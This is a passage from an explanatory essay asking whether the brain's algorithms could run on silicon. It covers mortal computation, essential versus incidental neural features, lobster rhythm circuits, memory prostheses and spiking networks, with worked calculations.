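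A silicon replacement would therefore differ from the neuron in what it does as well as in what it's made of. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, uses timing as the simplest example. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a chip is still a perfect duplicate if it takes a millisecond longer or two processes fall slightly out of step, because functional similarity comes in degrees. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the small differences add up, and eventually the person behaves differently.

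Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, rejects the argument from metabolism, largely because metabolism divides into modules. If the modules that keep a cell alive are distinct enough from those that process signals, an engineer might be able to copy only the ones that process signals. The modules are probably more distinct in some cases than in others, and ATP is a hard case because the same molecule does both jobs.

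### What a replacement has to preserve

Functionalists can accept nearly all of this and reply that a replacement needs to preserve only what matters for the behaviour in question. Chalmers argues that a close approximation is good enough because neurons are noisy. A neuron's response to a given signal varies within a range, and a chip that responds within the same range does as well as the neuron reliably could.

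The unreliable synapses described earlier show how wide the range can be. Suppose 100 spikes reach a synapse that releases neurotransmitter with probability 0.2, independently for each spike. The expected number of releases is 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the same synapse might release 17 times on one occasion and 24 on the next. An artificial synapse that released 22 times would be well within the variation the brain already has to tolerate.

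Godfrey-Smith answers that this looks at only one operation at a time. Neurons change with use, so small differences affect later responses and build up over the years. This is true, but it would also be true of two runs of the same living brain. If chance releases had gone differently in the past, your brain would be slightly different today, but we wouldn't say it had lost any abilities. It is more useful to compare the range of ways a brain could develop with the range of ways its replacement could. A chip that drifted steadily in one direction would fail this test even if each of its responses looked normal.

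The two sides disagree less about practical matters than their conclusions suggest. Cao mostly doubts that everything an ordinary brain does can be duplicated. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and she cites artificial networks that model parts of the visual system as fairly successful alternative realisations. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot could genuinely perceive and learn, though differently from an animal. An engineer who wants to use the brain's method of navigating, for example, could accept both views and still pursue that goal.

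To refute premise 1 for a particular ability, the critics would have to show that the ability depends on some detail of living cells that nothing on a chip could replace. Finding another chemical that affects neurons isn't enough, because the chemical might contribute only noise, or a few lines of code might reproduce its effect. The functionalists need to say which behaviour they mean, over what period, and how much error they will accept. Cao notes that someone duplicating a few hundred milliseconds of activity might be able to ignore the cell's capacity to change, but that this capacity matters much more for learning and memory.

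Separating a computation from its matter also requires a level of description that works by itself. *Is the mind a program?* suggests a test. If spikes are the right level, it should be possible to predict which neurons will fire next from which are firing now, with no information about the chemistry. The essay allows that the prediction may be only approximately right, which makes the test more useful because one can ask how much each added detail improves accuracy.

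Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that what happens between input and output doesn't matter to having a mind. Pelczar discusses a body controlled by an immense set of spreadsheets, which look up each sensory input and return the movement that the original brain would have produced. Whether or not such a body would have a mind, nobody could build it. With only 100 on-off sensors and ten successive readings, there are 2^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^301, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system has to compress all those cases into a manageable procedure, and a reimplementation sets out to copy the brain's procedure.

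### Can the brain's levels be pulled apart?

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) deny that the brain has a procedure that could be extracted in this way. In their own summary, published in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they say that the brain mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and that each constantly alters the other. They also say that the brain's levels are inseparable. A programmer can ignore the transistors, but a brain has no boundary between the algorithm and the physical parts, so changing the implementation changes the computation. They summarise this as "the algorithm is the substrate" and attribute it to the brain's tight energy budget.

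Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes one of their examples, an enzyme called protein kinase A. It compares a neuron's own activity with that of the neurons it signals to, gradually accumulates evidence, and triggers a change in the network once it has enough. This is a slow chemical process inside a cell that affects the whole circuit, so a model of spikes alone would miss it. But this description barely mentions chemistry, and a chip could also subtract one activity level from another, keep a running total, and switch something when the total passed a threshold. The enzyme may do other things that this leaves out, which may or may not matter. The example shows that the computation involves more than spikes, which is a weaker conclusion than that it can't be separated from the matter that runs it.

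The appeal to energy also fits poorly with the conclusion. Milinkovic and Aru call the tight coupling between levels a strategy for achieving robust intelligence with very little power. If that's why the coupling evolved, it looks like the kind of feature premise 2 describes. A machine with more power might manage without it, unless the brain has since come to rely on it for other purposes.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, cited in SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), asks why we should believe that the computation behind consciousness can't be separated from the matter that runs it, when we don't believe this about many other things the body does, such as controlling movement. The cells that control an arm are as wet and as short of energy as any others, yet ordinary digital processors control robot arms.

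Lau's question mentions consciousness because most of these authors care chiefly about it. Whether a machine has experiences is a separate question from how well it performs. Milinkovic and Aru say that digital systems can become more capable, and they allow that a conscious machine needn't be biological if it computes in the right way. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, responds to Seth and Godfrey-Smith that such claims rest on an ambiguity in the word "computation". John Searle held that a device could copy the formal pattern of a brain's firing and still lack its mental states, a view that Cuda (1985) disputed in *Against Neural Chauvinism*. One can take either side in these disputes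 and still think that a silicon system could remember, plan or find its way as well as a brain does.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, treats separating a computation from its hardware as an engineering choice with drawbacks. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he explains that people designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it lets the same program run on any number of physically different machines. Hinton calls a model that can be run this way immortal, because it survives the loss of any particular machine.

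A computer that learns could do without this guarantee. Suppose an analog chip multiplies an input by a weight by passing a current through a component whose conductance represents the weight. The currents from many components simply add together on a wire, so the chip computes a weighted sum with very little energy. But no two components are quite alike. If g is the intended setting and ε the component's error, the output is

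y = Σ_j g_j (1 + ε_j) x_j

and the errors are different on every chip. If a component is 10% too strong and the task needs a weight of 0.99, training will settle on g = 0.9. Copy that setting to a chip where the same component is 10% too weak, and the effective weight is 0.81. That is why Hinton, like the review mentioned earlier, calls such computation mortal: what the chip has learned dies with it. Mortal computation needs a learning algorithm that can work without an accurate model of the hardware.

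A mortal machine can still pass knowledge to another that learns to imitate its outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful. The amounts of information suggest why. Choosing one answer from a list of a thousand conveys at most about 10 bits, while copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights transfers about 1.1 trillion bits at once. The gap is vast, though the comparison is a little unfair because the learner has to match only the behaviour, not every weight.

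Exact copies can also learn together. Thousands of them can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. In two separately trained analog chips, or two people, corresponding connections may have quite different functions, so an average would be meaningless. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The abstract of an earlier lecture, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

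Mortal computation's main advantage is lower energy use. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use the 20 femtojoules quoted earlier to add two 32-bit numbers, which is around 200,000 times the minimum for erasing 32 bits. Their more practical point is that a machine could avoid the large amount of energy needed to move data by computing where it stores its weights, as a synapse does.

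That saving doesn't always require tying a model to one device. Digital chips from Cerebras and Groq kept memory on the same chip as the processor and could still run copied models. A design has to give up exact copying only when it saves energy by tolerating differences between devices.

Ororbia and Friston extend Hinton's idea of mortal computation considerably. By their definition, a mortal computer has a boundary through which it senses and acts on its surroundings, and it works to keep certain internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive. It must also infer, learn and revise its own structure, on hardware designed together with its software. The most advanced type would repair and reproduce itself. They suggest that artificial general intelligence may need this kind of computing, because they see intelligent behaviour as closely connected to staying in existence.

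Ororbia and Friston's definition doesn't require living tissue. One of their examples is the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. When its variables went out of range, it switched to another configuration, and kept switching until one brought them back. It could also adapt to physical damage. The homeostat shows that a machine can regulate itself without cells, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a mortal body, because an ordinary, copyable program can carry out the same kind of search. To support that stronger claim, Ororbia and Friston would need to identify an ability that mortal machines have and copyable ones can't acquire.

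The fact that a brain's knowledge dies with it also doesn't count against premise 1, which is about the algorithm, not what a particular brain has learned with it. A mouse's memories die with it, but its offspring inherit the instructions for growing a brain that learns in much the same way. This way of learning works in the offspring even though their individual brain cells and connections are different, so it can't depend on the exact quirks of the parent's brain. It may still depend on properties that all mouse neurons share, and we can't learn from inheritance which of those a chip would need.

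## How to tell an essential feature from an incidental one

The designers of the convolutional network could leave out a feature of the cortex because they knew what their detectors were for. Nobody knows that much about most of the brain, and people who argue over whether spikes or dendrites matter often mean different things by "matter".

A feature is essential to a function if a system with the same computing resources loses the function without it. It is incidental if an engineer can remove it, or replace it with something else on another substrate, and keep the function. Resources must be held fixed because a big enough machine can compensate for the loss of almost any feature. If a network needs a hundred times as many units to perform the function without some feature, the feature was contributing to it, and a test that ignored the extra units would not show this.

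Whether a feature is essential also depends on the function in question and on the substrate. Neurons often have several kinds of ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, with overlapping effects. Whittington and Dorrell note that this redundancy keeps a neuron's electrical behaviour steady when the temperature changes. A crab in a tidal pool needs this redundancy, but one in a tank at constant temperature may not, and a chip with a quartz clock can do without it.

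Whether a feature is essential also depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, keeping the weights only roughly equal lowered a network's accuracy by about two percentage points, so exact sharing is essential only if that loss is unacceptable.

### Details that constrain and details that serve

Whittington and Dorrell sort the brain's details by a slightly different question, whether a scientist has to understand them to work out the brain's algorithms. Some details constrain the brain, such as the fact that a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second. Others only serve it, and would be just as useful whatever algorithm it was running. These include redundant ion channels and the types of inhibitory neuron that keep a circuit's activity stable.

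| Role | Details that Whittington and Dorrell assign to it |
|---|---|
| Limits which algorithms the brain can use, or how its neurons divide up the work | Firing rates can't be negative; spikes and strong connections use energy; long axons take up space and energy; learning uses only local signals |
| Affects how neurons carry out the algorithm, but not which algorithm it is | Small local circuits, the layers of the cortex, neurotransmitters, chemicals that adjust whole circuits |
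| Plays a lesser role in most known cases | Ion channels, spikes, rules for changing synapses, dendrites, astrocytes and similar cells, proteins and gene activity inside the cell, the balance of excitation and inhibition, rhythmic activity |

Learning appears in the table twice. Whittington and Dorrell say that the restriction to local signals makes exact backpropagation implausible in a brain, yet they list the rules for changing synapses among the minor details, probably because they are mainly interested in how a trained brain works and largely set aside how it was trained.

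The main evidence for treating biological detail as incidental is that models with very little of it have explained a lot. A model of learning from reward accounts for the firing of dopamine neurons, and another explains how animals keep track of which way they are facing. These models consist of point neurons and weights, with no spike timing, dendrites or ion channels. Artificial networks trained on a task also often develop units that respond like the neurons of an animal doing a similar task.

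That is encouraging, but it only lists models that worked, mostly in areas where the task is simple to state. Whittington and Dorrell offer their list of minor details only "if pushed" and give several exceptions. Some neurons compute with the timing of spikes, others have more than one meaningful kind of electrical event, and dopamine can mark synapses in a way that affects which memories the brain later replays. They call the thesis "a long way from substantiated". To confirm it for some part of the brain, we would have to know what that part computes and then work out how. In vision, researchers often can't even say what the task is.

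A detail that constrains the brain's algorithm also isn't necessarily essential to a chip. A limit on firing rates, for example, may have shaped the algorithm without applying to a chip. A detail that only serves the algorithm may still be vital to a living brain, and then a chip needs some counterpart, such as a clock or error correction. An engineer therefore can't use the top row of the table as a list of what to build.

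### Two neurons and two variables

A small calculation shows how a limit can shape a brain's code without changing what the code contains. Suppose an animal has to keep track of two unrelated quantities, s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Two neurons can each take one of them, which gives a separate code:

z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂

Or both neurons can respond to both quantities, which gives a mixed code, turned through 45 degrees:

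z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Suppose we measure energy use as the average of z₁² + z₂². The average of s² over the range from −1 to 1 is 1/3, so the separate code uses 2/3. In the mixed code the cross terms cancel and z₁² + z₂² equals s₁² + s₂², so it also uses 2/3. If firing could be negative, a brain would therefore have no reason to use one code rather than the other.

Real firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a constant offset that raises its lowest value to zero. An offset of b adds b² to the neuron's mean squared firing rate. In the separate code, the lowest value is −1, so the offset is 1 and each neuron's mean squared rate is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. In the mixed code, z₁ reaches its lowest value, −√2, when both quantities are −1. Its offset is therefore √2, and its mean squared rate is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The other neuron has the same mean squared rate because it reaches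 −√2 when s₁ is −1 and s₂ is 1.

| Code | Cost if firing may be negative | Cost if firing must be zero or more |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Mixed at 45 degrees | 2/3 | 14/3 |

So the mixed code's total is now 75% higher. At any other angle θ the total is 2/3 + 2(1 + |sin 2θ|), so even a little mixing raises it, and 45 degrees raises it most. The two codes still carry exactly the same information, because we can recover s₁ from the mixed neurons, offsets included, as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 − 2 and s₂ as (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

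*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this for linear codes and independent quantities, though one theorem later needed assumptions that the published version had left out. The researchers also trained artificial networks on data with six hidden factors. Networks that had to keep activity non-negative, and were penalized for high activity and large weights, developed a separate group of units for each factor. When the researchers removed any one of these constraints, units mixed the factors again. With nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

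The preference for separate neurons also depends on the animal's environment. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that it depends mostly on whether the quantities can reach their extremes together. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are now spread evenly over a diamond, so that |s₁| + |s₂| is never more than 1. The separate neurons still need offsets of 1, but the mixed neurons need only 1/√2. The energy is then 7/3 for the separate code and 4/3 for the mixed code, so mixing is more efficient. In one of their simulations, deleting a single data point changed which code was best.

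This may explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Their pattern warps toward rewards in some experiments but not in others. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the reward's position could vary independently of the animal's.

A chip can store negative numbers, and storing a large number takes about as much energy as storing a small one. An engineer who wants a machine to remember s₁ and s₂ can therefore use either code, so having each neuron stand for one thing seems incidental to that function. It might still be worth keeping because people can more easily read codes in which each unit has a single meaning. Whittington and colleagues got competitive scores on a standard test of such codes by imposing the brain's limits on a network.

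In other cases a limit can favour one algorithm over another. Whittington and Dorrell analyse a puzzle, devised by Jarvis and colleagues, in which a network has to label four points. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The third input is the label multiplied by a number Δ. The network can read the label from the third input with two neurons, which requires large weights if Δ is small, or it can use four neurons, one for each point.

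The sum of squared weights is 4/Δ for the two-neuron solution, which reads the third input, and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-neuron one. The two sums are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, and above that switching point the two-neuron solution has the smaller sum. At Δ = 1 the sums are 4 and about 4.6, and at Δ = 1/2 they are 8 and about 5.3. Both networks label the four points perfectly, but if the third input later dropped to zero, only the four-neuron network would still give the right signs. A limit on weights can therefore affect how a system handles situations it hasn't met. In this puzzle, though, lifting the limit might change nothing, because Jarvis and colleagues had already derived the same switching point from how fast a network learns each solution.

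### Energy and wiring

The calculations above treat energy as an abstract penalty. Levy and Calvert instead estimated how much energy the cortex uses to send signals and how much it uses to compute with them, which is far less. From these estimates, they predicted that the cortex gets the most information for its energy when a neuron adds up about 2,000 successful synaptic signals before it fires. That is close to the value they get from anatomical and physiological data. The best number would presumably be different on a chip that divides its energy differently between communication and computation, so copying the 2,000 would make little sense.

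The brain uses most of its energy whether or not it is working on a task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports an analysis by Jamadar's lab that compared studies of glucose use and blood flow. It found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest. If so, the pressure to save energy probably shaped the brain's permanent organization more than how it handles any one task.

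Long axons take more material and energy than short ones, so it helps to put neurons that often communicate close together. Whittington and Dorrell point out that artificial networks with an added penalty on wire length develop maps much like those of the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells have similar preferences. Without the penalty, shuffling the units in a layer along with their connections would not change what the network computes. The layout of the maps therefore looks incidental to the computation.

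Chips also need to limit communication, and the figures from Wu and colleagues for moving data on them suggest that the problem is at least as serious there as in the brain. A feature that reduces communication is therefore a better candidate to keep than one that exists because a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. It may also have other uses. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes networks trained to use little energy. They learned to predict their next input and suppress the part they had predicted correctly. Someone who found this in a brain could correctly describe it as a way to save energy or as a way to anticipate the world.

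### Many circuits, one rhythm

Engineers can fairly easily test whether a feature of an artificial system is essential by removing it, but cutting something out of a living brain usually disturbs much else. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for less disruptive evidence, such as natural variation. If a property differs widely between animals that all perform a function normally, its exact value can't be essential to that function.

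The stomatogastric ganglion, Byrnes's example of a circuit that nobody can fully explain, is a good place to try this. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a repeating, fixed order to move food through the animal's gut. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses. Five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels, gave 150 combinations of neurons. Five or six strengths for each synapse, from no effect to nearly complete control of the receiving neuron, gave 135,000 combinations of strengths. The researchers simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

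About 20% of the circuits fired their bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

These circuits had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a lobster-like rhythm with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. The seventh, which connects two of the follower neurons, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, a value near the bottom of the range, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This connection is also weak in real lobsters, which is some evidence that the model resembles the animal.

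An engineer couldn't simply set the synapses at random, since almost 98% of the combinations failed the strict test. Nearly every value can work as long as the others compensate for it, so the function depends on a balance between them. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested this idea experimentally and found that synapses can offset differences in how excitable the cells are.

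Other modelling also shows that circuits with very different parameters can produce nearly the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits whose rhythms closely matched in timing, though 7 of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the permitted values. But *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), which uses a more detailed version of the Prinz model, found that the circuit tolerates changes to its synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels.

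In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues call their own model only semi-realistic. They also note that real circuits have to work under many chemical signals that alter their rhythm, and that fewer of the 452,516 models might pass if they had to do the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* similarly argues that disturbances can expose differences between circuits that otherwise look identical. For example, two lobsters might have the same rhythm at rest but respond differently to the same injected current.

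Natural variation also can't show whether a feature is essential if that feature never varies. Every lobster in the study had spiking neurons, so we can't learn from the 99 recordings whether a rhythm needs spikes. Byrnes's one line of Python suggests that it doesn't, but testing whether the difference would affect the animal requires putting something artificial into the circuit.

### Electronic parts in living circuits

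Experimenters have done this with the same ganglion. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999) announced that its researchers had connected an electronic neuron, built from $7.50 worth of Radio Shack parts, to a group of 14 neurons from the California spiny lobster. They removed crucial living neurons, which disrupted the rhythm, and then restored it by wiring in the electronic one. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published a paper on such mixed circuits, *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*.

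A detailed description of one of these neurons involves hundreds of variables, but the team's electronic version had three. Abarbanel (2000), in *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, explains that recordings from the living cells supported using so few, because they showed only three to five independently changing quantities. A handful of equations could therefore describe the behaviour that all the channels and molecules produced together.

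In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992), Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues connected living neurons to simulated ones running in real time on a digital signal processor. UCSD therefore wasn't quite right to call a later experiment the first time that artificial and living neurons had worked together in a network. The advantage of the 1992 method is that the experimenter knows everything about the artificial cell and can change one property at a time.

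A successful substitution is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the rest of the circuit is real and the experimenter can't have left out anything important about it. But living tissue adapts. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder added a simulated neuron that slowed the pyloric rhythm, and the living part of the circuit responded by speeding up over some hours. A replacement may therefore work partly because its neighbours have adjusted to it. The lobster device also replaced a neuron's part in only one rhythm for the length of an experiment, whereas philosophers imagine a replacement that lasts a lifetime.

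Theodore Berger and colleagues have tried a more ambitious device, which stands in for part of the hippocampus. There, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. The team recorded spikes from both areas while an animal did a memory task, and fitted a mathematical model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's. A device can then use these predictions to time its stimulation of CA1. *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (Berger, Hampson and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of this in rats. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a later review, rats with the connection between the two areas chemically disabled succeeded less than 50% of the time without the device and more than 90% with it.

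The human studies have used epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. In the first trial, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), stimulation based on the model improved short-term memory for images by 37% and performance on a test that also covered longer retention by 35%. These are relative gains, so a person who would have remembered 60 images out of 100 would remember about 80 with stimulation.

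*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports on 25 people, some with a history of head injury. Each patient saw an image, picked it out from others a little later, and took a recognition test at least 15 minutes after the session. On some trials the patient received four seconds of stimulation in a matched pattern, one that the model associated with success. On others the pattern was random or mismatched, or there was no stimulation. Scores were about ten percentage points higher with the matched pattern than with no stimulation, whether or not the patient had a history of head injury. With a random or mismatched pattern, patients who had suffered a serious head injury scored about ten points lower than with no stimulation (60.2% against 70.6%), while those with no history of head injury scored about the same. This suggests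 that the benefit comes from the pattern and not just the current.

These results look better than they should because Roeder and colleagues left buildings out of the analysis. Some patients received a fixed pattern for each type of image, and on trials involving buildings this always made memory worse. Roeder and colleagues said the category had been badly designed, which may be true, but they excluded it after seeing those results.

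The latest trial of the fixed patterns had weaker results. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested 14 patients with five types of image. Stimulation made a significant difference in only 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image type, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. Patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain did better, with changes in 37.9% of cases and more than four improvements for each decline. The team admits that the patterns it derived had low accuracy. Two reviews from 2026 are cautious about the whole field. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, think nobody has yet established how widely the first human result applies, and *Advances in neuroprostheses*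 calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

The rat experiment is better evidence that a machine can take over a step in a brain's processing, because the normal connection was not working. In the human trials, the hippocampus was still at least partly working, and the device assisted it. With both kinds of device, the surrounding tissue still learns and stores the memories, and the model has to be fitted afresh to each patient's neurons.

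The surrounding tissue also limits what we can learn about spikes from such experiments. A prosthesis has to accept spikes and produce pulses that imitate them, because the neighbouring neurons don't respond to anything else. This would be true even if spikes were only a convenient way to send signals along an axon. A machine with no living parts could use some other signal, and we can't determine from experiments with hybrid circuits whether it would lose anything.

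### Brains without a layered cortex

Comparing species can also help show whether a feature is essential. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Mammals have since evolved a neocortex with six layers, while the corresponding region in birds, the pallium, is mostly arranged in clusters. Some birds can still think flexibly, which suggests that six layers aren't essential for it.

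But crows and parrots are very clever. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would choose a tool, or a token they could exchange for food, to use up to 17 hours later, and did about as well as apes in similar tests. Johan Lind has since argued that a fairly simple model of associative learning can produce this sort of behaviour without planning. But he makes the same argument about apes, so it gives more reason to doubt that either animal plans than to doubt that ravens do as well as apes.

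Birds manage this with small brains that hold many neurons for their size. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Comparing birds and primates by neuron count rather than brain weight therefore comes reasonably close to holding computing resources equal. The finding also suggests that the number of neurons in the right region matters more than how they are layered.

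Birds may have a circuit similar to that of the mammalian cortex, but in a different shape. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls and found that many fibres in the sensory parts of the pallium cross at right angles, much as they do in the mammalian cortex. A similar circuit would fit with Whittington and Dorrell's view that layers affect how the brain carries out an algorithm but not which algorithm it uses. It would also mean that anyone who used birds to justify ignoring the cortex's wiring would be leaving out too much.

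Comparing bird and mammal brains is much less useful for showing that a feature is essential. Both have spikes, unreliable synapses and a tight energy budget, but both are also made of neurons inherited from a common ancestor. A feature they share might be necessary for intelligence, or it might result from building anything out of neurons. To tell which, we need a system made of something else that has arrived at the same solution.

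An animal that can't see a landmark can still estimate where it is by adding up its own movements. Flies and mammals both appear to do something like this with networks in which a patch of activity represents the current estimate and shifts as the animal moves or turns. Whittington and Dorrell report that artificial networks trained to add up movements develop the same mechanism. Since these networks run on ordinary computers, the mechanism can't be merely a consequence of living tissue, and it probably has something to do with the problem of adding up movements.

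The artificial networks aren't completely independent evidence, however, because they consist of simplified neurons, and researchers often train them with non-negative activity and a penalty on energy, which reintroduces some of the brain's limits. The choice of network also affects the result. Whittington and Dorrell note that on some sequence-memory tasks, a plain recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) learns a method like that of the prefrontal cortex, while a network with a separate memory store learns one more like the hippocampus's. Since both networks can do the task, neither method is essential to it.

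## Spikes: a working principle or a way to send signals down a living wire

All the animals compared so far have spiking neurons, so the best evidence on whether the brain's algorithms need spikes comes from artificial networks, which engineers can build with or without spikes. To interpret that evidence, we need to know what spikes do for a living cell.

### Why neurons spike

A voltage at one end of an axon leaks out through the membrane as it spreads. At distance x it has shrunk to

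V(x) = V(0) e^(−x/λ)

where λ is typically around a millimetre or less. If λ is one millimetre, a signal of 100 millivolts falls to 37 millivolts after a millimetre and to about 0.005 after a centimetre, where noise would drown it. Some human axons are about a metre long.

An axon rebuilds a spike along the way, so the spike doesn't fade. When the voltage at one point crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and let in charged atoms. These drive the voltage there up to full height, which pushes the next stretch of axon over its own threshold. Because the axon rebuilds every spike to the same height, the height carries no information, and the cell can signal only by whether and when it fires.

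Some neurons that signal over short distances don't use spikes. The light-sensitive cells in the human eye, and most of the cells they connect to, signal with smoothly varying voltages across a fraction of a millimetre. The ganglion cells, whose axons run from the eye to the brain, use spikes. This suggests that spikes are largely a way to send signals over long distances. But many neurons with short axons also spike, so distance can't be the only reason, and saving energy is probably another. A cell that signals with a steady voltage may have to keep releasing neurotransmitter to maintain its message, while a spiking cell can stay silent most of the time.

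Wires on a chip also degrade signals, but amplifiers can restore an eight-bit number as well as they can a single pulse. Spikes are in one respect harder to send on a chip than in a brain, where each axon belongs to one neuron and a spike doesn't need to be labeled with its sender. Chips don't have enough wires to give each neuron its own. Stanford's *Our Technology*, a description of the university's neuromorphic chips, explains the usual solution, in which the chip outputs the address of each neuron that fires and looks up that neuron's targets in memory. With a million neurons, the chip has to send a 20-bit address for every spike.

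### Firing rates and spike times

In a rate code, the message is a neuron's average firing rate over some period. Reading the rate is slow. A neuron that fires at most 50 times per second can produce between zero and five spikes in a tenth of a second, so a receiver that counts for that long can distinguish only six levels. In a timing code, the message depends on when the spikes occur. For example, a neuron might fire sooner when its input is stronger.

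Simulations usually divide time into T steps and allow each unit at most one spike per step. A rate code then has T + 1 levels, from no spikes to T of them. An ordinary binary number needs only log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent the same levels, so a rate code needs 15 time steps to match four bits. A timing code with at most one spike also has T + 1 levels, since the unit can fire at any of the T steps or not at all. It takes as long as the rate code but needs far fewer spikes.

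Sound localisation is a clear case of timing carrying the content. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, but a human head is only about 20 centimetres wide and sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the delay is never much more than 0.6 milliseconds. People can detect differences of around a hundredth of a millisecond. No neuron could convey this by its firing rate in any reasonable time. In the barn owl, axons of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and a cell responds most strongly when both signals reach it together. Which cell responds most therefore indicates the sound's direction. (Whether mammals use the same arrangement is disputed.)

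A program that replaced these spikes with average firing rates would lose the direction. But it could use recordings from two microphones instead, and compute

C(d) = Σ_t L(t) R(t + d)

for each possible delay d, where L and R are the left and right signals. The delay with the largest sum is the best estimate of the difference in arrival time. At 100,000 samples per second, each step of d is a hundredth of a millisecond. So the arrival times are essential to this function, but a machine can represent them with ordinary numbers.

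### Training a network that spikes

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, which is a problem if the units spike. A spiking unit's output is

S = 1 if v ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

where v is its voltage and θ its threshold. If v is 0.9 and θ is 1, a slightly larger weight still leaves the output at 0. The derivative of S is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative, so almost every weight gets an error signal of zero and the network doesn't learn.

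The standard remedy is a surrogate gradient. The unit still sends only 0 or 1, but during training the program replaces the missing derivative with a smooth bump, such as

1 / (1 + k|v − θ|)²

With k set to 10, a unit at 0.9 gets a value of 0.25 and a unit at 0.5 gets about 0.03. Training therefore mostly adjusts units that nearly fired or only just did. This is the variant of backpropagation mentioned earlier, and Al Mubasher and Awad note that spiking networks that scale well rely on it. It uses a lot of memory because the program has to record past time steps. The alternative is to train a conventional network and convert it into a spiking one, but the converted network tends to require many time steps.

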